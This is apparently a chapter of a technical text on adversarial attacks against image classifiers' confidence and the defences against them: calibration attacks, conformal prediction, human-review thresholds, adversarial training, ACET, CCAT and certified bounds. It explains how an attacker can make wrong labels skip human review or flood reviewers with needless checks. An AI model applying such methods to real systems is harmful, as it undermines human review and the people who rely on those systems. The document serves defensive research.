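Good calibration on test data is even weaker evidence of how a classifier will behave under attack. If a test of 10,000 pictures turns up no confident errors, the true rate among similar pictures could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the usual 95% confidence limit. An attacker can search for those rare cases, and can also search among pictures unlike those in the test.

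With two classes, temperature scaling can't change which of two pictures is the more confident one. At temperature T, the confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

where Δ is the margin between the classes. This rises with Δ at every temperature, so the picture with the wider margin always comes first. If an attacked picture ranked above a clean one before scaling, it still does afterwards.

With more than two classes, changing the temperature can change which of two pictures has the higher confidence, because confidence depends on the margins over all the rival classes. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives an example in which the first picture has class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the second has 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, the first picture's confidence becomes 0.70 and the second's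 0.75. A low temperature gives more weight to the closest rival, which has a probability of 0.39 in the first picture and only 0.23 in the second.

The possible changes of order are limited. With K classes, the picture that leads its closest rival by more is certain to rank higher at temperature T if the two leads differ by more than

T · ln(K − 1)

At T = 1, this is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. No temperature helps when each of the attacked picture's margins, ranked from smallest to largest, is wider than the clean picture's margin of the same rank. The classifier is then more confident about the attacked picture at every T.

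Studies of ordinary mistakes disagree about whether rescaling confidence improves the ranking of predictions. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that rescaling rarely changes the ranking enough to matter. Kalita and Singh likewise measured an average AUROC of 0.876 both before and after temperature scaling. But Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved the ranking, often considerably. Galil and colleagues' networks had a thousand classes and Kalita and Singh's had at most ten, which may explain part of the difference, since more classes leave more room for reordering.

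### Changing the confidence and leaving the label alone

An attacker may want to change only a classifier's confidence. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), Galil and El-Yaniv made very small changes to images that lowered the confidence of right answers and raised that of wrong ones, without changing any label. The ImageNet networks they attacked became more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. One version of the attack needed no knowledge of the network.

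The linear classifier from the discussion of small perturbations shows how easily an attacker can change the confidence without changing the label. Moving every pixel value of a colour picture by one level out of 256 shifted the score by 5.9. If the right class leads by 7, the confidence is 99.9%, and the same change can reduce the lead to 1.1 and the confidence to 75%. If a wrong class leads by 0.5, the change can raise the confidence in that class from 62% to 99.8%.

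An attacker can do damage by lowering or raising a classifier's confidence without changing the label it predicts. Lower confidence sends correct labels to human reviewers and wastes their time, while higher confidence lets wrong labels skip review. Monitoring accuracy alone would not detect either change.

In *Calibration Attacks* (2024), Obadinma, Zhu and Guo studied four kinds of attack on a network's confidence: making the network underconfident, making it overconfident, making its calibration as bad as possible, and randomising its confidence. The attacks worked on convolutional networks and transformers with few queries. The defences the researchers tried, including some designed to counter these attacks, still had significant limitations.

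These results also limit what checking labels can achieve. If an attacker only raises the network's confidence in a mistake it would have made anyway, blurring or compressing the image may not change the label, because the attack didn't produce that label.

### Asking several networks

Averaging several networks can change the ranking of pictures by confidence in ways that temperature scaling can't. If one network is certain and four others disagree, the average confidence drops. Rabanser and Papernot find that combining different models improves the ranking of ordinary answers more than rescaling does. But the networks have to differ. When Kalita and Singh trained five last layers on the same features, averaging them raised the AUROC only from 0.851 to 0.854.

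An attacker can search against every network in an ensemble at once, and Galil and El-Yaniv's attack also worked on ensembles. Extra networks make the search harder but don't guarantee protection, as was also the case when Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images against three networks.

### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. A simple version for 90% coverage works as follows:

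1. Take 999 labelled pictures that the network didn't train on.
2. For each, compute 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the true label. Large values mean that the network did badly.
3. Sort the values and take the 900th smallest. Say it is 0.8.
4. For a new picture, return every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

The guarantee holds for any network, provided the new picture and the 999 others are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new picture's value is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it is among the lowest 900 with a probability of at least 90%.

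Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a set of labels that includes the true one at a chosen rate, on the condition that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. An attacker who designs a picture after seeing the network breaks this condition. If the attack gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99, the true label has at most 0.01 and is left out of the set. The set then contains only the wrong label, and the user is falsely reassured because small sets are supposed to signal certainty.

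Akhavan Attar and colleagues note that overconfident softmax scores can also make label sets misleadingly small for difficult or unfamiliar pictures. They adjust each picture's set using energy, a quantity based on a soft maximum of the logits. For one common way of building sets on CIFAR-100, this cut the average size from 30.9 labels to 23.6 at 99% coverage. The adjustment probably wouldn't help against PGD, because in Kalita and Singh's tests energy separated clean from attacked pictures no better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.022 at the largest budget.

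Kalita and Singh use the conformal method for a different guarantee, that none of the six mild changes will alter a picture's label. They certify a picture if its margin exceeds a threshold, which they set using unlabelled pictures. With the permitted failure rate at 5%, they certified 23% of pictures, and 98.9% of the certified labels were correct, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The rule certified less than 1% of corrupted pictures. An attacker could still exploit it, because it depends only on the margin and PGD widens the margin of the wrong class.

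Robust versions of conformal prediction extend the original guarantee to small attacks. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler et al., 2022) averages a picture's score over many copies with random noise added. A small change to the picture can shift this average only slightly, and a formula gives the largest possible shift. The method then loosens the rule for including labels by that amount. This makes the sets larger, but they still contain the true label at the guaranteed rate, even under the worst allowed attack.

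Yan, Romano and Weng showed in 2024 that this guarantee was flawed in practice, and fixed the flaw. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced the computation by using about 150 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, while earlier methods needed around 10,000 to keep the prediction sets reasonably small.

These guarantees cover only changes to an ordinary picture that stay within a stated limit. A picture of an overturned bus is far outside any such limit, and a pattern that shows no object has no true label for the prediction set to contain.

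### A threshold that sends doubtful pictures to a person

Gogulapati tested a confidence threshold without an attacker, using a network that labels 92.92% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. The system accepts the network's confident answers and sends the rest to a person, aiming for an error rate of at most 5% among the accepted answers.

Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled pictures to choose the threshold. The chosen rule accepted 845 of them, with 15 errors, a rate of 1.8%. The upper limit on the true error rate was 4.04%, after allowing for the small sample and the many candidate rules the study compared, which is within the target. With 250 labelled pictures, the limits were wider, and the best rule that met the target accepted about 71% of test pictures.

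On the 10,000 test pictures, the rule with 1,000 labelled examples had these results:

| | Pictures | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted automatically | 8,480 | 175 | 2.1% |
| Sent to a person | 1,520 | 533 | 35.1% |
| All | 10,000 | 708 | 7.1% |

If the person makes no mistakes, looking at about one picture in seven cuts errors from 708 to 175.

Now suppose an attacker adds 100 altered photographs, each of which the classifier mislabels with confidence above the threshold. The system accepts all 100, bringing the total to 8,580 accepted pictures with 275 errors. The error rate is 3.2%, still within the 5% target, so someone who monitored only the overall rate would see no reason for alarm.

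The attacker could also lower the confidence of 1,000 pictures that the system would have accepted, without changing their labels. The person would then have to check 2,520 pictures instead of 1,520, and most of the additional ones would already be labeled correctly.

Checking a random sample of accepted pictures doesn't rely on confidence. If the person also looks at a random 2% of them, or about 170, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of the attacker's 100 photographs. A person would usually recognise the object, since the changes are small. But the sample would also contain three or four of the network's ordinary mistakes, so one more wrong label wouldn't by itself reveal an attack.

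## Training a classifier to be less sure on such inputs

Thresholds, consistency checks and prediction sets leave the classifier unchanged. Training it differently can make it harder to fool, or less confident when it is fooled. Most such methods search for difficult pictures during training and add them to the training data. The classifier is usually trained to give the true label for a slightly altered photograph, and to give every class equal probability for a picture that belongs to no class.

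### The right label under small changes

Adversarial training uses the true label as the target. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical in 2014, because the fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient per picture, while the earlier L-BFGS search was too slow to repeat throughout training. They minimised

½ · J(x, y) + ½ · J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)), y)

which gives a picture and its attacked version equal weight. The program recalculates the attack at every step, so it always suits the network's current weights.

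For a linear classifier with two classes, the effect is easy to calculate. If the right class leads by a margin Δ, the attack reduces the lead by ε · m · n, and the loss on the attacked picture is

ln(1 + exp(ε · m · n − Δ))

In the earlier example, moving all 150,528 values by one level lowered the margin by 5.9. A picture with a margin of 3 therefore has a loss of 0.05 before the attack and 2.95 after it. Training can reduce the loss under attack by widening the margin or by shrinking weights that add to m without helping much to tell the classes apart. At a margin of 12, the loss under attack is only 0.002. The formula gives a lower loss when the margin is wide enough to survive the attack, but lower confidence by itself never reduces the loss.

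On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this training cut a maxout network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size during training hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%. But when the adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its mean confidence was still 81.4%, compared with 97.6% for the ordinary network.

The new network's 17.9% error rate on adversarial digits made for it is probably too optimistic. Adversarial digits made for the ordinary network caused a slightly higher error rate in the new one, 19.6%. An attacker with full access to a network should do better than one using examples made for another network, so the single-step attack must have missed some of the new network's weaknesses.

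Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD) and stated the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over the weights: average of [ maximum of loss(x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the budget ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's best result against the current weights, and the outer minimum is the training procedure's response. In practice, the two alternate:

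1. Take a batch of labelled training pictures.
2. Run PGD on each picture against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using their true labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and continue with the next batch.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the training is useful to the extent that PGD finds pictures nearly as bad as the worst ones. The 100,000 random starts described earlier suggest that it does.

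A PGD step takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten PGD steps takes about eleven times as much as ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) gives this as the reason the method is hard to scale up.

### How robust the best models are

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests adversarially trained models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It also lists any known result from a stronger attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 RobustBench models listed for robustness to small pixel changes with ordinary classifiers. The table shows a leading robust model for each image collection.

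| Pictures | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

On 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the best normally trained model makes 50 mistakes and the robust model makes 632. Under attack, the robust model makes 2,629 mistakes, while a normally trained model on the same leaderboard gets every picture wrong.

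Part of the difference in ordinary accuracy comes from the design of the networks. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design, where published figures existed. The robust models' ordinary accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many older models, and the ordinary accuracies come from different papers and training recipes, so they are approximate.

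Defences have improved, but the improvement has taken a lot of computing and data. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues now has 44.04% accuracy under attack, about 30 points below the leader, a much larger network trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the real ones. Four other defences on the list keep less than 2% accuracy under attack.

The ImageNet figure of 62.12% may be a little high because it comes from AutoAttack alone. That model uses MeanSparse, a modification added after training, and attacks adapted to MeanSparse lowered its score on CIFAR-10 from 75.28% to 73.10%. RobustBench lists a similar drop on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The leaderboard has no entry newer than 2024, so it would miss any later improvement.

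The table reports accuracy but not confidence, so it doesn't show how sure the models are of the answers they still get wrong. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, most adversarially trained networks are underconfident. One likely reason is that the attacks keep causing mistakes during training, which discourages large logits.

### Attacks that the training didn't include

Adversarial training protects mainly against the attack it uses. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained a network on photographs of house numbers against attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network rejected low-confidence answers, with the threshold set to accept 99% of its correct answers on unaltered pictures. The error rate among accepted answers was 56.0% under the limit used in training and 88.4% when that limit was doubled.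 It was 99.4% for attacks limited by straight-line distance (L2) instead of by the change to each value.

Training against several distance measures at once didn't solve this. A CIFAR-10 network trained against three of them had an error rate of 53.2% at a budget of 0.03 and 89.4% at 0.06.

Training a network to resist small changes also does little to protect it from pictures without an object. Stutz and colleagues started from random noise and used PGD to raise the confidence in any class, again moving each value by at most 0.03. For the ordinary house-number network, 87.1% of the resulting images passed the threshold, compared with 86.3% for the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, 83.3% passed for the ordinary network and between 72% and 79% for five robust ones. On MNIST, every image passed with both kinds of training.

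One explanation is that the training target leads the network to be highly confident everywhere within the perturbation budget around a training picture. There is no sensible way to continue that high confidence beyond the budget, because the label has to change somewhere, and nothing in the training encourages the network to become unsure there.

### Low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed a different target for pictures that belong to no class. Besides proving that ReLU networks become certain of sufficiently extreme inputs, they added noise images to the training data and penalised any confidence in them. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

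average cross-entropy on labelled pictures + λ · average of ln c(z) over noise images z

where c(z) is the network's confidence. The second term is highest, at 0, when the network is certain of a class. With ten classes it is lowest, at −2.30, when every class gets a probability of 0.1. They set λ to 1 and used equal numbers of photographs and noise images.

Half of the noise images were training pictures with their pixels shuffled, and the rest were uniform random noise. Blurring created some larger patches in the noise, and rescaling then restored the full range of contrast.

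CEDA only lowers confidence at the noise images it happens to draw. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) also covers their surroundings, by replacing the second term with

λ · average over z of [ maximum of ln c(u) over all u within ε of z ]

As in adversarial training, PGD approximates the inner maximum. It starts from a noise image and takes 40 steps to find a nearby image on which the network is as confident as possible, and training then lowers the confidence there. The budget was 0.3, so each pixel value could change by almost a third of the full range. Such a large budget would be unreasonable for photographs because it could change the correct label, but images near noise almost never contain a real object.

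The table gives mean confidence for the CIFAR-10 networks. The attack on noise used 200 steps at test time.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
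| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

CEDA fully corrects the classifier's overconfidence on plain noise, but a search starting from the same noise brings the confidence back up to 0.985. Only ACET keeps confidence low under this search, and it does so without reducing accuracy. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.87% with both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET.

Neither method changes the confidence on CIFAR-100 or classroom photographs. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce when the foreign pictures are similar in structure to the training pictures. A network has to be confident about new photographs of cats and trucks, and blurred noise gives it no information about which other photographs should get low confidence.

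The lower confidence partly carried over to adversarial examples, which the network never saw in training. With ordinary training, the network was nearly always more confident on adversarial examples than on clean pictures, with an AUROC of 0.034. ACET raised this only to 0.512, about the level of guessing. The benefit varied between networks, with an AUROC of 0.778 for house numbers and 0.267 for CIFAR-100.

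ACET is also less effective against noise in general than the result on altered noise suggests. In the researchers' earlier test with brightened noise, the share of valid pictures that kept a confidence above 95% on the CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% with ordinary training and 3.4% with ACET. On the house-number network, the share was still 50.2% with ACET.

The design of the noise may explain such gaps. Every noise image spans the full range from black to white, so an all-black or all-white picture differs from it by 1 at some pixel, far beyond the budget of 0.3. Nearly all-black pictures, like those SPOOF produces, also differ from it by far more than the budget. ACET may still lower the confidence on such pictures, but only if the network generalises from noise to pictures not covered in training.

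### Real photographs as examples of the unfamiliar

Outlier exposure replaces the noise with a large collection of real images from outside the classifier's classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes the target as a uniform distribution over the classes. The extra loss for a foreign picture z is the cross-entropy with that target:

−(1/K) · sum over all K classes of ln pᵢ(z)

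With ten classes, this penalty is 2.30 when all the probabilities are equal. If one class has a probability of 0.99 and the other nine share the rest equally, it rises to 6.12. CEDA's penalty depends only on the top class's probability, while this one grows whenever any class gets a very small probability.

Real images address the weakness visible in the CIFAR-100 row, since a network can learn from them what photographs of other things look like. According to the survey, researchers in neighbouring fields arrived at much the same idea under other names, such as background modelling. However, someone has to choose the images and remove any that contain one of the classes. The range of inputs covered still depends on that choice, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with an extra class for fooling images.

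Outlier exposure in its basic form has no inner maximisation, so it is vulnerable to the kind of search that defeated CEDA. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein reported in 2022 that small adversarial changes to an out-of-distribution image can restore high confidence even in a network trained to be unsure about such images. They also used better-adapted attacks to break two published defences against these changes.

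### Proving that confidence stays low

A search that finds no confident pictures may have missed some. Interval bound propagation can prove that there are none by calculating limits on every value in the network. Suppose two pixel values are 0.5 and 0.2, each can change by up to 0.1, and a unit multiplies them by 2 and −1 and adds the results. The sum is 0.8 for the original picture and can change by at most 0.1 · (2 + 1) = 0.3, so it stays between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this calculation for each layer gives limits on the logits and therefore on the confidence.

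The resulting limits are safe but often far too cautious. If two units both copy the same pixel, their difference is always zero, but the method treats them as independent and allows a difference of up to twice the budget. This slack builds up from layer to layer. The limits end up too loose to be useful for a network trained in the usual way, so training has to tighten them directly.

This greatly lowers accuracy when the goal is the right label. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is proven to label 32.24% of test pictures correctly under any perturbation of up to 8/255, but its accuracy without any attack is only 44.73%. AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven figure is close to the network's true accuracy under attack.

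Low confidence on foreign pictures is an easier goal, because the network can give almost the same answer for a picture and all its slightly changed versions. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein applied this idea in their 2020 method GOOD, which minimises a proven upper limit on confidence around foreign training pictures. They reported little loss of accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the proof covers changes of up to 0.01 per colour value, or about two and a half levels out of 256.

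Two years later, they judged GOOD more harshly, as hard to train and a significant limit on accuracy. Their new method, ProoD, leaves the classification to an ordinary network and adds a second network that estimates the probability q that a picture belongs to any of the K classes at all. The final probability of class i is

q · pᵢ + (1 − q)/K

where pᵢ is the first network's answer. However certain the first network is, the confidence can't exceed q + (1 − q)/K. If interval limits show that q stays below 0.2 throughout a neighbourhood, the confidence with ten classes stays below 0.28. The order of the classes doesn't depend on q, so combining the networks changes no labels and costs no accuracy. A suitable design for the second network also drives q towards zero far from the data, which removes the certainty that the ReLU theorem predicts there.

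The neighbourhoods are small compared with the changes that produce fooling images. SPOOF moves a single colour value by up to 1, which is a hundred times the proven range for CIFAR-10, so a proof for one black picture does not cover the same picture with a few bright pixels. A low limit around foreign pictures also does not protect a photograph of a cat, where q has to be high.

### Confidence that falls with distance

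Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, or CCAT, links small changes to unfamiliar pictures. Stutz and colleagues train on attacked photographs, but the target becomes less certain as the change grows. For a change δ, the true class has the target probability

λ + (1 − λ)/K, where λ = (1 − size of δ / ε)¹⁰

and the other classes share the rest equally. The size of δ is the largest change to any value. With ten classes, the target for the true class is 1 for an unaltered picture, 0.41 at a tenth of the budget, and 0.10 from half the budget onwards. The attack used in training looks for the highest confidence in any wrong class, since a low-confidence error would only lead to a rejection.

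The idea is that a network can extend equal probabilities to perturbations beyond the budget more easily than it can extend high confidence. The table compares three CIFAR-10 networks, each with a confidence threshold that accepts 99% of correct answers on unaltered pictures. It shows the error rate among accepted answers, except for noise, where it shows the share of pictures accepted.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
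|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| Each value changed by up to 0.03, as in training | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Each value changed by up to 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2 distance of up to 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Ten pixels changed by any amount | 84.7% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Border of three pixels changed by any amount | 96.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 83.3% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
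| Blur, noise and other corruptions | 12.3% | 16.2% | 8.5% |

CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training on the attack both were trained on, and better on all the others. The result on noise is the clearest case of protection carrying over from one family of inputs to another, because the training used only altered photographs. But that test was fairly narrow. The search had to stay within 0.03 of uniform random noise, and the test did not include evolved patterns or nearly black pictures.

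### Stronger attacks on the same method

Stutz and colleagues had found CCAT unusually hard to attack. On house numbers, their best single attack produced a 23.6% error rate, while taking the worst result for each image across all their attacks and restarts gave 39.1%. The large gap suggests that each attack missed many adversarial examples and that more effort might find others.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, attacked it again with a stronger set of attacks. They compared it with ordinary adversarial training plus a confidence threshold, and with their own method, which runs a small attack on each picture and rejects the picture if its label changes. The table gives the share of test pictures that the network misclassified or rejected without an attack, or that an attacker got accepted with a wrong label.

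| Pictures and budget | Adversarial training with threshold | CCAT | Adversarial training with the label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.4% | 16.8% | 3.9% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100% | 24.5% | 9.6% |
| House numbers, 8/255 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 44.2% |
| House numbers, 16/255 | 88.2% | 94.5% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 72.3% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 89.5% | 91.2% | 82.9% |

On MNIST, CCAT still protected against changes larger than those used in training. On house numbers, it lost the clear advantage it had in the first tests, and on CIFAR-10 it did much worse than plain adversarial training. Chen's team attributes CCAT's weaker results to the stronger attacks it used, though the two studies set their thresholds differently and the team was promoting a competing method. The team attacked digits and photographs but not noise, so the 0% on altered noise comes only from the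 original tests.

Chen and colleagues also object to counting every rejection of an altered picture as a success. For 99.3% of the MNIST test digits, some change of at most 0.02 made CCAT reject the digit. This follows from CCAT's design, because with a training budget of 0.3, the target confidence for a change of 0.02 is only 0.55. A person would not notice such a small change, but an attacker would need nothing larger to overload the human reviewers.

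*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) raises another objection. CCAT's training controls the probability of the true class, but a user doesn't know the true class and sees only the highest probability. When a picture is misclassified, the highest probability belongs to a wrong class and may not fall as intended.

### How much rejection can gain

Rejecting doubtful pictures seems easier than labelling them correctly, but for small changes the advantage is limited. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves that a classifier which can reject pictures and withstands changes of size ε can be turned into one that never rejects and withstands changes of size ε/2. The construction is short:

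1. If the original classifier accepts the picture, use its label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search within ε/2 for a picture that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

If an attacker has changed a photograph by at most ε/2, the search will find an image the classifier accepts, because the original photograph is in range and qualifies. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, and the classifier correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance. The search could take impossibly long for a real network, so this result describes what the classifier has learned but doesn't provide a practical defence.

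The theorem gives a way to check claims about detectors. The paper examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector was claimed to achieve at least 80% success on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 26/255, while the best classifier managed 44% at half that budget. The claim was therefore either wrong or evidence of a major advance that the detector's designers had not noticed.

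The results of Chen and colleagues pass this test. Their label check succeeds on 56.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, which implies that a slow classifier exists that succeeds on 56.7% at 4/255. Existing classifiers exceed that rate even at 8/255.

The paper also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2 can be turned into a detector for changes of size ε. The detector rejects any picture if a change of up to ε/2 would alter the classifier's label. If the leading CIFAR-10 model's 73.71% accuracy at 8/255 held against every possible attack, a perfect search for such changes would turn the model into a detector that succeeds on 73.71% of pictures at 16/255. But the detector would also reject or mislabel up to 26% of unaltered pictures. Both theorems concern changes to pictures that have a correct label, so they don't limit how well training can reduce confidence in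 patterns that contain no object.

### Unusual poses

For a familiar object in a strange pose, a correct label is better than low confidence. Classifiers that are robust to small pixel changes can still mislabel such objects, as Dong and colleagues found with viewpoints that cause misclassification.

Here too, distance from the training pictures is a poor measure of how confident the classifier should be. A new photograph of an upright bus differs from every training photograph by far more than a few levels per pixel, yet the classifier has to label it confidently. Training that lowered confidence everywhere outside these small neighbourhoods around the training pictures would make the network useless on ordinary photographs. CCAT avoids this by also training on unaltered pictures, but its target does not distinguish an upright bus from an overturned one.

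ACET's results on CIFAR-100 are the closest evidence of how methods that train on noise would handle unusual poses. The classifier stayed as confident as before on realistic pictures of unfamiliar things. A picture of an overturned bus is at least as realistic, so these methods may not lower confidence on it either. Outlier exposure could even do harm if the outlier images included familiar objects from odd angles, since the network would then learn to give them no label.

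The direct remedy for errors on unusual poses is to train the classifier on those poses, although Alcorn and colleagues found that this generalized poorly to other objects of the same kind. Such training aims to make the classifier give the right label from every angle, and it does not penalize confidence on pictures that show no object.
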